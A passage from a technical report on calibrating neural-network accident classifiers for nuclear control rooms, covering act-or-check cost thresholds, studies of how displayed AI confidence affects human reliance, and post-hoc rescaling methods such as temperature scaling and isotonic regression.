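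A wrong diagnosis can also distort later displays. The forecasting program in the HPR1000 paper takes the type and severity of the accident from an earlier diagnosis and predicts how the plant's readings will develop, with a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The program receives the diagnosis as a label without a probability, so the range doesn't account for the chance that the label is wrong.

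### When to act and when to check

Suppose that a further check costs 1 unit, mostly in lost time, and that acting on a wrong diagnosis costs 20. Suppose also that the check always reveals the true accident type. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, acting at once has an expected cost of 20(1 − p), so it is the better choice only if

20(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.95

More generally, if a check causes a loss of c and a wrong action causes a loss of L, the crew should act without checking only when p is above 1 − c/L. The table compares what a crew would do if it believed the display with what it should do.

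| Displayed probability | Share of such diagnoses that are right | Crew's choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Act | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | Act | 2.0 | 1.0 (check) |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Check | 1.0 | 0.4 (act) |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Check | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the crew expects a loss of 0.4, but the actual loss is 2, twice the loss from checking. The crew could not tell this from the display.

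A wrong probability does harm here only if the displayed and true values lie on opposite sides of 0.95. A classifier that reports 0.80 when it is right half the time is badly overconfident, but the crew would check either way because both values are below 0.95. ECE still includes the full gap, so it is a poor measure of how often a crew will make the wrong choice.

A missed check can also cause a larger loss than a needless one, up to 19 units compared with at most 1. If a wrong action caused a loss of 200 units, the threshold would rise to 0.995, and a developer would need about 600 test runs without an error to show that diagnoses above that threshold are accurate enough.

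Real checks miss some wrong diagnoses. If a check catches only 80 per cent of them, the expected loss with checking is 1 + 20(1 − p) × 0.2, and the threshold falls to about 0.94. At a true probability of 0.90, this loss is 1.4, still lower than the 2 expected without a check. If the check catches only half of the errors, the two choices have the same expected loss. A crew that has already seen "98 per cent" may look less carefully, which would make the check less effective.

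Underconfidence causes needless checks while the accident continues, and may lead a crew to ignore a useful classifier altogether. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with less trust in an AI more often rejected advice they should have taken. Across tasks, trust's correlation with this under-reliance ranged from −0.90 to −0.74, and its correlation with over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations use averages at each level of trust, so the link is probably weaker for a single decision.

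### Experiments with displayed confidence

The cost example assumes people act on the number they see. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from eight facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 40 more, first making their own prediction and then choosing whether to use the AI's instead. Some saw a message saying the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

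Workers who saw the message used the AI's prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80 per cent. The message made little difference when confidence was between 50 and 80 per cent. Workers who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. But the message did not make workers' final answers more accurate. Workers were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the AI 75 per cent, but both tended to find the same cases difficult, so the workers' own judgement was no better when the AI was unsure.

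Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's calibration. They asked 126 people, in three groups of 42, to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI that was 70 per cent accurate in every group then gave its answer and a confidence, which averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group. Each person did 10 practice tasks and 30 test tasks without feedback.

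| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who noticed the miscalibration | 29% | – | 26% |

Average confidence that was 10 percentage points too high thus removed about 40 per cent of the benefit, and average confidence that was 10 points too low removed about 45 per cent. The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. In this task, a wrong answer about a photograph counted the same whichever mistake caused it, so the two harms were similar in size, but they might be very different in a control room.

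People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if they see enough of its mistakes. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue to whether it was right. Participants judged 50 of its answers and learned the truth after each. Those with an overconfident AI initially accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers, but only 19 per cent by the last ten trials, and their overall accuracy rose from 55 to 87 per cent. The group for whom high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong had more trouble, and 44 per cent of them failed to learn the pattern.

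Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people adjust the stated confidence c to a perceived accuracy v:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w · log[c/(1 − c)]

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly a person responds to its confidence. Both change after each answer, by an amount that depends on how far v was from the outcome. At the start, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, although people varied widely. With these values, a newcomer would treat a stated 98 per cent as about 96 per cent and would still act in the cost example.

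Control-room crews would get much less feedback than the participants in Li and Steyvers' study, where the AI was wrong on half of the trials and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. A crew using a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no errors in ten diagnoses, and it would see far fewer than ten real accidents. Simulator training could supply the feedback, but if the classifier is calibrated only in the simulator, the crew would learn to trust a percentage that is wrong in the plant.

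However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a question-answering task, the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the accompanying explanation. A control-room display would also show more than a percentage, so the percentage's effect on operators may depend on the other information shown.

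### Would trained crews be misled?

A search in October 2026 found no experiment that gave licensed nuclear crews accident probabilities with different degrees of calibration. The studies of lay people are good evidence that people respond to displayed confidence and rarely notice a modest error in it without feedback, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a control room. Li, Yang and their co-authors warn that people may be more cautious when the stakes are high. Zhang and her co-authors suggest that displayed confidence might improve decisions if people knew things that the AI didn't, as an experienced crew might.

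A crew would probably not act on the classifier's percentage alone. Operators also compare instruments, consult one another and follow written procedures. These procedures usually require them to confirm that the coolant is well below boiling and that there is enough water in the pressuriser before they stop the emergency pumps. These checks could catch a LOCA that the classifier had labelled SGTR.

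Confidence in one's own judgement also offers some protection. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers to visual reasoning puzzles differed from an AI's. They adopted the AI's answer in 81.8 per cent of cases when they were least sure of their own, and in 35.9 per cent when most sure. A trained crew may be harder to sway for the same reason, but even an experienced crew may have little basis for being sure in the first minutes of a small break.

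The objection assumes that people check just as carefully when the displayed confidence is high. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They had 131 students choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds for each. A program recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw accurate labels showing whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent.

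The students had the information to work out the answer, and in practice without the program they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. But they rejected only 64 per cent of wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident", compared with 74 per cent of those labelled "somewhat confident". They also decided faster. Relying more on advice that is right 90 per cent of the time is reasonable. But if the label were wrong and the advice were right only 60 per cent of the time, they would accept about 14 wrong recommendations in every 100, instead of about 10 with the "somewhat confident" label. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much time pressure contributed to these results.

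In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes simulator studies in which faulty automated advice led even experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in which nuclear operators used a diagnostic program on a full-scope simulator. Their diagnoses improved, so they evidently took account of the program, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a confident wrong answer.

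*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018) points out that procedures, too, may not be enough to guide operators when several problems interact. A crew might rely most on a classifier in such an accident, but a classifier trained on NPPAD would have had no training examples in which a safety system also failed.

Cross-checking therefore makes a wrong probability less dangerous, but operators may cross-check less when the percentage is high. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three full-scope simulator studies in which licensed nuclear crews used displays designed to make automation easier to observe. A similar study could measure whether a high percentage reduces cross-checking by giving crews the same wrong diagnosis at 70 and 98 per cent and recording which checks they skip.

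### Number, word, ranking or track record

A display can state the probability as a percentage or as a frequency. Zhang and her co-authors chose frequencies because earlier research had found them easier to understand, but they rounded to tenths, so a probability of 0.98 becomes "10 times out of 10". Such rounding would be a bad choice for accident diagnosis, because every probability above 0.95 would look like certainty. But a display that showed "98.2 per cent" would imply more precision than a test on 143 runs can support.

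Words are quicker to read than numbers, but they hide differences within a category, and people may misunderstand the boundaries. The developer should set those boundaries by the measured share of correct diagnoses, because a label such as "highly confident" is only as reliable as the probability it is based on. A few levels can still be useful. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, students running a simplified plant simulation performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted them more.

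The format in which an aid shows its certainty may matter less than designers hope. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid showed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used the aid. In Tatasciore and colleagues' own study, students who saw confidence labels were no better overall at telling right advice from wrong than students who didn't.

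*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display for abnormal events that puts the top diagnosis in a yellow panel. The operator can select the panel to see a ranked list of candidate diagnoses with their confidence levels. The display also shows whether the plant's readings meet the entry conditions of the relevant procedure, which gives the operator evidence that doesn't depend on the softmax output. The paper doesn't report any test of the display with operators.

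Showing the percentages only after an extra step may keep a crew from fixating on a doubtful number, but it also hides near-ties, such as the earlier 0.52 for an SGTR against 0.48 for a LOCA. A panel that showed only "SGTR" would look the same whether the probability was 0.52 or 0.98. A ranking without percentages also hides near-ties, and it isn't guaranteed to include the true accident. A prediction set, by contrast, is built to contain the true accident at a rate the developer chooses.

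A classifier's overall accuracy is of limited use for judging its answer on a particular accident. In a study by McGuirl and Sarter, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots who saw an aid's confidence in each case were less prone to over-reliance than those told only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that telling people how many false alarms to expect from a mine-detection aid did not significantly improve their detection of mines.

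A more specific record might help more, such as "named SGTR at this confidence in 10 test runs, right in 6", because it would show both the accuracy and how few runs it rests on. The display should also state that the runs came from a simulator.

Warning crews that a classifier is overconfident does not replace correcting it. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during the ten practice tasks. About three quarters recognised a miscalibrated AI. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than unwarned participants had, but they also rejected correct advice more often. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without the warning and well below the 12.5-point gain among people who had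 a calibrated AI and the same support.

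## Rescaling the outputs after training

A developer can correct an overconfident classifier without retraining it by using a short formula to turn its outputs into better probabilities. To fit the formula, the developer runs the network on the calibration set and adjusts the numbers in the formula to bring the corrected outputs as close as possible to the true accident types. The simplest formula has one adjustable number, and the most flexible have hundreds. A more flexible formula can correct more kinds of error but needs more calibration data.

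### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together and lowers the confidence, while one below 1 raises the confidence, which corrects underconfidence. Guo and colleagues proposed this use of temperature in 2017 and chose the temperature that gave the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

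Suppose that a network gives the logits 8, 4 and 0 for LOCA, SGTR and MSLB in 1,000 calibration cases, each from a different run. It reports "LOCA, 98.2 per cent" every time, but only 867 of the cases are LOCAs, while 117 are SGTRs and 16 are MSLBs. The average log loss at temperature T is

L(T) = log[exp(8/T) + exp(4/T) + 1] − 7.404/T

where 7.404 is the average logit of the true type, (867 × 8 + 117 × 4 + 16 × 0)/1,000.

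| Temperature | LOCA | SGTR | MSLB | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.614 |
| 1.5 | 0.931 | 0.065 | 0.004 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.198 | 0.052 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.557 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, where the corrected outputs match the true shares. The slope of L is zero when the average logit, weighted by the corrected probabilities, equals 7.404, and at T = 2 that average is 0.867 × 8 + 0.117 × 4 = 7.404. The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it has no other minimum, and a computer can find the right temperature in a fraction of a second. If overfitting has doubled a network's logits, a temperature of 2 undoes the doubling.

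Temperature scaling never changes which accident type the classifier predicts. If z_LOCA is larger than z_SGTR, then z_LOCA/T is larger than z_SGTR/T for any positive T, and softmax keeps that order. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so the method is safe to add to a finished classifier, but it can't correct wrong diagnoses.

All three outputs are correct in this example because the errors are divided between SGTR and MSLB in the proportion that the logits imply. If there had been 16 SGTRs and 117 MSLBs instead, the loss would be lowest at T = 2.64, with outputs of 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. All three would be wrong, because a single temperature can't make MSLB more probable than SGTR when MSLB has the lower logit.

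Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose the T at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy. On eight combinations of network and photograph collection, the two methods gave nearly the same result. For one network, the temperatures were 2.14 from log loss and 2.28 from matching the accuracy, and the ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.053 and 0.048 respectively. In the example with 117 MSLBs, however, the results differ. Matching the accuracy gives T = 2 and a correct 86.7 per cent for the LOCA, but it leaves the SGTR at 11.7 per cent, about seven times too high, an error that a developer would miss by checking only the confidence in the named type.

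If the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the temperature T cannot be fitted either by minimising log loss or by matching average confidence to accuracy. The log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the average confidence reaches the accuracy of 100 per cent only in that limit, where every prediction has a probability of 100 per cent. Adding one imaginary error to the calibration set prevents this, but the temperature then depends mainly on that error.

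### Guo and colleagues' results in 2017

Temperature scaling became popular because it did so well in Guo and colleagues' comparison, which covered 19 combinations of network and data set, mostly photographs and some documents. It lowered the ECE in 18 of them. The exception was a classifier of news articles whose ECE was only 0.009 to begin with. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the overconfident wide network mentioned earlier from 0.150 to 0.023.

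The table shows a 110-layer network's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 5,000 calibration images for each. Vector scaling, matrix scaling and isotonic regression are more flexible corrections.

| Correction | ECE, 10 classes | Error rate, 10 classes | ECE, 100 classes | Error rate, 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.046 | 6.2% | 0.165 | 27.8% |
| Temperature | 0.008 | 6.2% | 0.013 | 27.8% |
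| Vector | 0.009 | 6.4% | 0.013 | 27.8% |
| Matrix | 0.010 | 6.4% | 0.255 | 38.8% |
| Isotonic | 0.008 | 6.4% | 0.050 | 28.4% |

With ten classes, the corrections perform about equally well, so temperature scaling's main advantage there is that it doesn't change the diagnoses. With 100 classes, matrix scaling made both calibration and accuracy much worse.

These networks are now old, and some newer ones are underconfident rather than overconfident. The results also give little information about individual classes, because this ECE averages over all of them. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training, calibration and test data came from the same distribution, which is reasonable for a shuffled collection of photographs but not for data that come partly from a simulator and partly from a plant.

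### One overconfident accident type

In a simplified example, a classifier with two accident types predicts LOCA in 100 calibration runs and SGTR in another 100, always with 95 per cent confidence. Of these diagnoses, 95 of the LOCA ones are right, but only 70 of the SGTR ones. The logit gap is 2.94 in every run, so any temperature T gives all 200 diagnoses the same confidence. The log loss is lowest when that confidence equals the overall accuracy of 82.5 per cent, which happens at T = 1.90.

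| Diagnosis | Share right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCA | 95% | 95% | 82.5% |
| SGTR | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |

Temperature scaling has halved the calibration error for SGTR but left the probabilities for LOCA less well calibrated. The overall ECE, the usual summary, falls from 0.125 to zero, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the scaling had fully succeeded. The SGTR probabilities would improve even less if SGTR diagnoses were rarer. With 900 LOCA diagnoses and 100 SGTR diagnoses, the best temperature is 1.17 and both types get a probability of 92.5 per cent, which is 22.5 percentage points too high for SGTR.

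One remedy is to use a separate temperature for each diagnosed accident type. Here a temperature of 1 for LOCA diagnoses and 3.47 for SGTR diagnoses gives confidences of 95 and 70 per cent respectively, without changing any diagnosis. But each temperature then depends only on the runs with that diagnosis. Estimating an accuracy of 70 per cent to within five percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 320 such runs.

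Accident studies have few runs for calibration. The SCOPE study's calibration set has 142 runs in four accident families, or about 35 each if spread evenly. With 35 runs, an accuracy of 70 per cent is uncertain by about 15 points either way. At SCOPE's average accuracy of 95.2 per cent, all 142 runs would contain only about seven errors. That is little data for fitting one temperature, and fitting one per family would leave fewer than two errors for each on average. A separate correction is impossible for the six NPPAD categories with a single run. Cutting the runs into windows doesn't solve this, because it adds no new accidents.

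### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each accident type its own multiplier w_k and offset b_k:

new logit for type k = w_k z_k + b_k

That makes 2K numbers for K accident types. Matrix scaling also lets every type's logit affect every other type's:

new logit for type k = Σ_j w_kj z_j + b_k

This takes K² + K numbers. As with temperature scaling, the developer fits them by minimising the log loss on the calibration set.

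Vector scaling can correct the probabilities in the two-type example. If d is the SGTR logit minus the LOCA logit, replacing d with 0.644d − 1.05 gives 95 per cent for the LOCA diagnoses and 70 per cent for the SGTR diagnoses. However, the offset changes some diagnoses. A window that the original classifier labelled "SGTR, 80 per cent" becomes "LOCA, 54 per cent", although the calibration set contained no window with an output near 80 per cent. This happens because the correction is a straight line fitted to two points and applied to every value between them. The changes may make the diagnoses more or less accurate, so a developer has to measure the accuracy again after vector scaling.

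Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers for photographs were nearly the same for every class, so vector scaling had little advantage over a single temperature. This may not hold for accidents. If the simulator varies one accident type over many break sizes and another over few, the network may overfit the two types to different degrees.

Matrix scaling failed on CIFAR-100 because it had too many parameters to fit. With 100 classes it has 10,100, about two for every calibration image. It worked with ten classes, where it has 110 parameters, or one for every 45 images. For SCOPE's four families, it would have to fit 20 parameters to 142 runs, or one for every seven. For NPPAD's 18 categories it would have to fit 342, and a calibration set with a fifth of the runs would contain only 243 runs.

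### Sigmoid scaling

Sigmoid scaling, or Platt scaling after its inventor John Platt, dates from 1999 and was meant for classifiers that give a score rather than a probability. It fits an S-shaped curve with two numbers, a and b:

q = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a·s + b))]

Here s is the classifier's score, and the developer again chooses a and b by minimising the log loss. For more than two accident types, the developer fits one curve per type, treating all the others as "not this type", then divides the results by their total so they sum to one. Like vector scaling, this method requires fitting 2K numbers and can change which type the classifier predicts.

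A raw softmax logit is a poor score because its meaning depends on the other logits. A LOCA logit of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.87 if the other logits are 2 and 0, but to 0.12 if they are 6 and 0, and a curve that takes only this logit as input gives both cases the same probability. The output p is also a poor score, because an S-shaped curve in p cannot leave every value of p unchanged, so the method distorts probabilities that were already right. The log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], avoid this problem because setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves good probabilities unchanged.

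### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher output never lead to a lower corrected probability, not that the correction follow a particular curve. It finds the step function that meets this condition with the smallest squared error. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fitting procedure. A program sorts the cases by output, and wherever a case breaks the rising order, it merges that case with its neighbour and assigns both the average of their values.

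Suppose that five calibration runs have SGTR outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that the second, fourth and fifth are SGTRs. The outcomes are then 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the program replaces both with their average, 0.5. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

The example also shows the method's main weakness when there are few runs. The method changes an output of 0.7 to a probability of 1 based on only two runs, and an output of 0.1 to a probability of 0 based on only one. The steps at the two ends of the range often have this problem, and most outputs of an accident classifier are close to 0 or 1.

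The number of steps grows with the data, up to one per case. For several accident types, developers fit one step function per type and rescale the results to sum to one. This can change which type the classifier names. For example, if the functions lower a LOCA output from 0.50 to 0.40 and raise an SGTR output from 0.45 to 0.50, the named type changes from LOCA to SGTR.

### Dirichlet calibration

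Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and co-authors introduced in 2019, corrects all the outputs together. It assumes that in each accident type the vector of outputs follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions for sets of positive numbers that sum to one. The density for type k is then proportional to a product of powers of the outputs p_1, …, p_K. Bayes' rule turns this into

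q_k ∝ exp(Σ_j w_kj log p_j + b_k)

This resembles matrix scaling and has the same number of parameters, K² + K, but it uses the logarithms of the outputs instead of the logits. It needs only the outputs, so it also works for classifiers that have no logits, which is why Clarté and colleagues describe it as an extension of temperature scaling to more general classifiers. With the off-diagonal weights at zero, setting w_kk = 1/T and b_k = 0 gives temperature scaling, and setting w_kk = 1 and b_k = log(plant share/training share) gives the earlier correction for accident frequencies.

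Dirichlet calibration has so many numbers to fit that it shares the weakness of matrix scaling. A penalty that pulls the offsets and the weights between different types towards zero helps, but it also removes much of the extra flexibility. The logarithms cause another problem. An output of one in a billion enters the formula as −20.7, and an output of one in a million as −13.8. Both probabilities are practically zero, but a small error in a weight can turn the difference between their logarithms into a visible change in the other probabilities.

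| Method | Numbers to fit, 3 types | Numbers to fit, 18 types | Can the named type change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector | 6 | 36 | Yes |
| Matrix | 12 | 342 | Yes |
| Sigmoid, per type | 6 | 36 | Yes |
| Isotonic, per type | Grows with the data | Grows with the data | Yes |
| Dirichlet | 12 | 342 | Yes |

### A test on launcher-engine valves

*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* compares uncorrected, sigmoid and isotonic outputs on faults in an electric valve that controls fuel flow in a space launcher's engine. The data come from a simulator, as in nuclear studies, but the classifiers are gradient-boosted trees rather than neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees add up the results of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of those before it. A neural network prepares their inputs by compressing each tenth-of-a-second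 window of 14 signals into a few numbers.

One classifier detects whether the valve is faulty. If it is, another identifies one of three faults: abnormal inertia, abnormal load, or all nine of the simulator's physical settings out of range at once. The researchers had simulated ten faults but dropped seven that could not be told apart using the signals. Before cutting the simulated runs into windows, they assigned 720 runs to training, 240 to calibration and 240 to a first test. A second test set of 900 runs arrived after development had ended. Faulty windows made up 75 per cent of the calibration set and the first test set, but only about 15 per cent of the second test set.

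The table gives the ECE with ten groups, followed by the largest gap in any group.

| Task and test set | Uncorrected | Sigmoid | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty or not, first test | 0.042; 0.332 | 0.041; 0.386 | 0.033; 0.570 |
| Faulty or not, second test | 0.439; 0.583 | 0.406; 0.646 | 0.403; 0.666 |
| Which fault, first test | 0.015; 0.066 | 0.068; 0.170 | 0.016; 0.094 |
| Which fault, second test | 0.016; 0.084 | 0.080; 0.198 | 0.019; 0.145 |

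For detecting a fault, isotonic regression lowered the average error on the first test set but raised the largest gap to 57 percentage points. The size of the improvement also depends on the number of groups. With five groups, the ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.008, but with 20 it fell only from 0.049 to 0.034. The five-group result implies that the group with the 57-point gap held at most 1.4 per cent of the windows, so the error hardly affects the average, but it could still mislead whoever sees it.

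Neither correction helped with naming the fault. The trees were already well calibrated, and the sigmoid correction raised their ECE more than fourfold. Its S-shaped curve may have distorted probabilities that were nearly right. An earlier comparison in the same study, with one training run per classifier, also suggests that the benefit depends on the initial calibration. For naive Bayes, a simple method that treats its inputs as unrelated, the corrections cut the ECE for naming the fault from 0.184 to 0.058 (sigmoid) and 0.035 (isotonic). For a single decision tree, they raised it from 0.032 to 0.076 (sigmoid) and 0.069 (isotonic). A developer should therefore measure the calibration error first and leave the outputs alone if it is small.

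On the second test set, both correction methods left an ECE of about 0.40 for detecting a fault, because they had learned from data in which faults were five times as common. When the researchers removed the runs with one type of valve movement, none of which had faults in this set, the share of faults returned to its original level and the miscalibration disappeared. The probabilities for naming the fault stayed well calibrated throughout, probably because the three faults remained in equal proportions.

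Correcting for the new fault rate would have required knowing it, which the researchers considered difficult in practice. They suggest raising the alarm threshold from 0.75 to 0.83, which they calculated from the fault shares, 0.75 and 0.15. Putting the odds of a fault (3 and 0.18) into the same formula gives 0.94, which by Bayes' rule is the output at which a faulty and a healthy valve are equally likely. Their own trial fits the higher figure better. A threshold of 0.92 cut false alarms over both test sets from 21 to 1, although the share of missed faults rose from about 30 to 40 per cent.

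The study is also limited because the researchers had already used the calibration runs to decide when to stop training and to choose settings. The classifiers may therefore have looked slightly better on those runs than on new ones.

### Corrections that depend on the readings

All these formulas give the same result for two windows with the same outputs, even if one is clean and the other is full of noise. *A confidence calibration method for reliable fault diagnosis* (2026), published in the Journal of Vibration and Control in February, instead uses a temperature that depends on the input, with strong noise as a main concern.

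 The temperature becomes a function of the window x:

q_k = exp(z_k/T(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T(x))

T(x) is always positive, so the named type still can't change.

The earlier model with one reading shows why this could help. Its display of "SGTR, 98.2 per cent" was right for a clean window but should have been 73.1 per cent when the noise doubled. The logit gap for the noisy window was 4 and should have been 1, so noisy windows need a temperature of 4 and clean ones need 1. A compromise temperature of 2 would display 88.1 per cent for both, 10 points too low for the clean window and 15 points too high for the noisy one. A function that estimated the noise from the window could give the right probability in both cases.

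However, the function has to learn this from examples. If the calibration runs contain little noise, it cannot learn from them how far to raise the temperature when noise appears. A flexible function can also overfit the calibration runs, as matrix scaling does.

Gharoun and colleagues aim at confident errors in particular. For each case, their method finds the 20 most similar cases in a separate set of labelled data and checks how well the network did on them. It uses this to sort the cases into "probably right" and "probably wrong". Cases in the "probably right" group go through ordinary isotonic regression. For the others, the method moves each output p towards an even split between the K classes:

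target = βp + (1 − β)/K

With ten classes and β = 0.65, an output of 0.98 becomes about 0.67. This step doesn't use the true labels, so the lower number is a warning, not an estimate of how often such cases are classified correctly.

The tests used only the CIFAR photographs. On CIFAR-10, with one of the two networks, the ECE was 0.066 without correction, 0.005 with ordinary isotonic regression and 0.036 with the new method. Gharoun and colleagues expected their method to do worse than isotonic regression because it deliberately lowers some confidences. The method also labelled 14.5 per cent of the images "probably wrong", but the network must have classified about two thirds of these correctly for the accuracies in the paper to match its overall accuracy of 91 per cent.

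At the strictest cutoff for calling an output certain, the new method gave confident wrong answers on 0.42 per cent of all images, compared with 0.045 per cent for the uncorrected network, and confident right answers on 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. The uncorrected network seems to have been underconfident, so a good correction would raise its confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Because a confident error in a control room may do far more harm than a needless check, these results are a reason to count confident errors before and after any correction rather than rely on the ECE.

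### Choosing the calibration runs

A correction fitted on training runs would usually make an overconfident network worse. Suppose a network classifies its training runs without error and gives the logits 8, 4 and 0 to 1,000 windows from LOCAs. The log loss is 0.018 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.5, so fitting would lower the temperature towards zero. If 1,000 windows from new runs get the same logits but only 867 are from LOCAs, the right temperature for them is 2.

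The calibration set, like the test set, must consist of whole runs kept out of training. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* recommends using about 20 per cent of the data for calibration. When runs are scarce, the developer can instead train five networks, each on all but a different fifth of the runs, and fit one temperature to all five networks' outputs on the runs they were not trained on. Every run then contributes to the correction. The final network, trained on all the runs, may need a slightly different temperature, and a separate test set is still needed to check the result.

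Separate runs from the same simulator solve only part of the problem, because they contain no information about how the simulator differs from the plant. In the model with one reading, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on simulated runs, so the fitted temperature is 1. If the plant's sensors have twice the noise, the right temperature there is 4. If a sensor reads 0.5 too high, the correction is to subtract 4 from every logit gap, which no temperature can do. If the simulated accidents are so easy to tell apart that the network is underconfident on them, the fitted temperature will be below 1 and will make overconfidence in the plant worse.

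Forest and Fink adapted a bearing-fault network to a new operating condition by training it on its own confident diagnoses there, but the network was overconfident, so many wrong diagnoses were included. They therefore corrected its outputs throughout the adaptation, and temperature scaling worked best of the four corrections they compared. Their method's calibration error was on average a quarter of that of an older adaptation method. The two methods differ in more than the correction, so the improvement can't be attributed to temperature scaling alone. Their method also needs plenty of data from the new condition, though the data can be unlabelled, and a nuclear plant has almost no accident data of any kind.

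A nuclear developer can fit the temperature separately on the ordinary calibration runs, the same runs with added sensor noise, accidents that begin at reduced power, and break sizes outside the training range. If the temperatures are all close to 2, the correction is probably not very sensitive to these differences. If they range from 1 to 4, the same logits of 8, 4 and 0 could give a top probability anywhere from 98 to 67 per cent, and the display should show that range or no percentage.

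## Models built to report their own uncertainty

Instead of rescaling a trained network's outputs, a developer can change how the network is trained or combine several predictions. The aim is to make the probabilities less extreme when the readings or the training data give little evidence for choosing between accident types. None of the methods below guarantees calibrated probabilities, so each needs the same test on held-out runs as an ordinary softmax classifier.

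### Losses that discourage overconfidence

With γ set to 2, focal loss multiplies a case's cross-entropy by 0.25 when the true type has a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.0004 when that probability is 0.98. Raising a correct 98 per cent to 99 therefore hardly lowers the loss, and training does less to keep increasing the logits. The finished network runs no slower, but it can be underconfident because focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule.

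Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an extra output to the network for an "unknown" class. For one training case the loss is

loss = −(1 − p_true)^γ · [t log p_true + β(1 − t) log p_unknown]

The target t starts at 1. After each pass through the training data it becomes a·t + (1 − a)·p_true, where a is close to 1, so it falls for cases where p_true stays low. The penalty β is the largest output other than the true type's, minus p_unknown, so it is zero when "unknown" is the largest of those outputs.

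The paper's worked example can be applied to accidents. Suppose the accident is a LOCA, with γ = 2 and t = 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 for LOCA, 0.3 for SGTR and 0.2 for "unknown" give a loss of 0.107. Swapping the last two outputs lowers the loss to 0.087, so training favours a higher "unknown" output over a higher output for a wrong accident type.

The table compares the ECE, averaged over five runs, of image classifiers trained in different ways. VGG-16 is another network design, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes.

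| Images and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | Focal loss | Socrates loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
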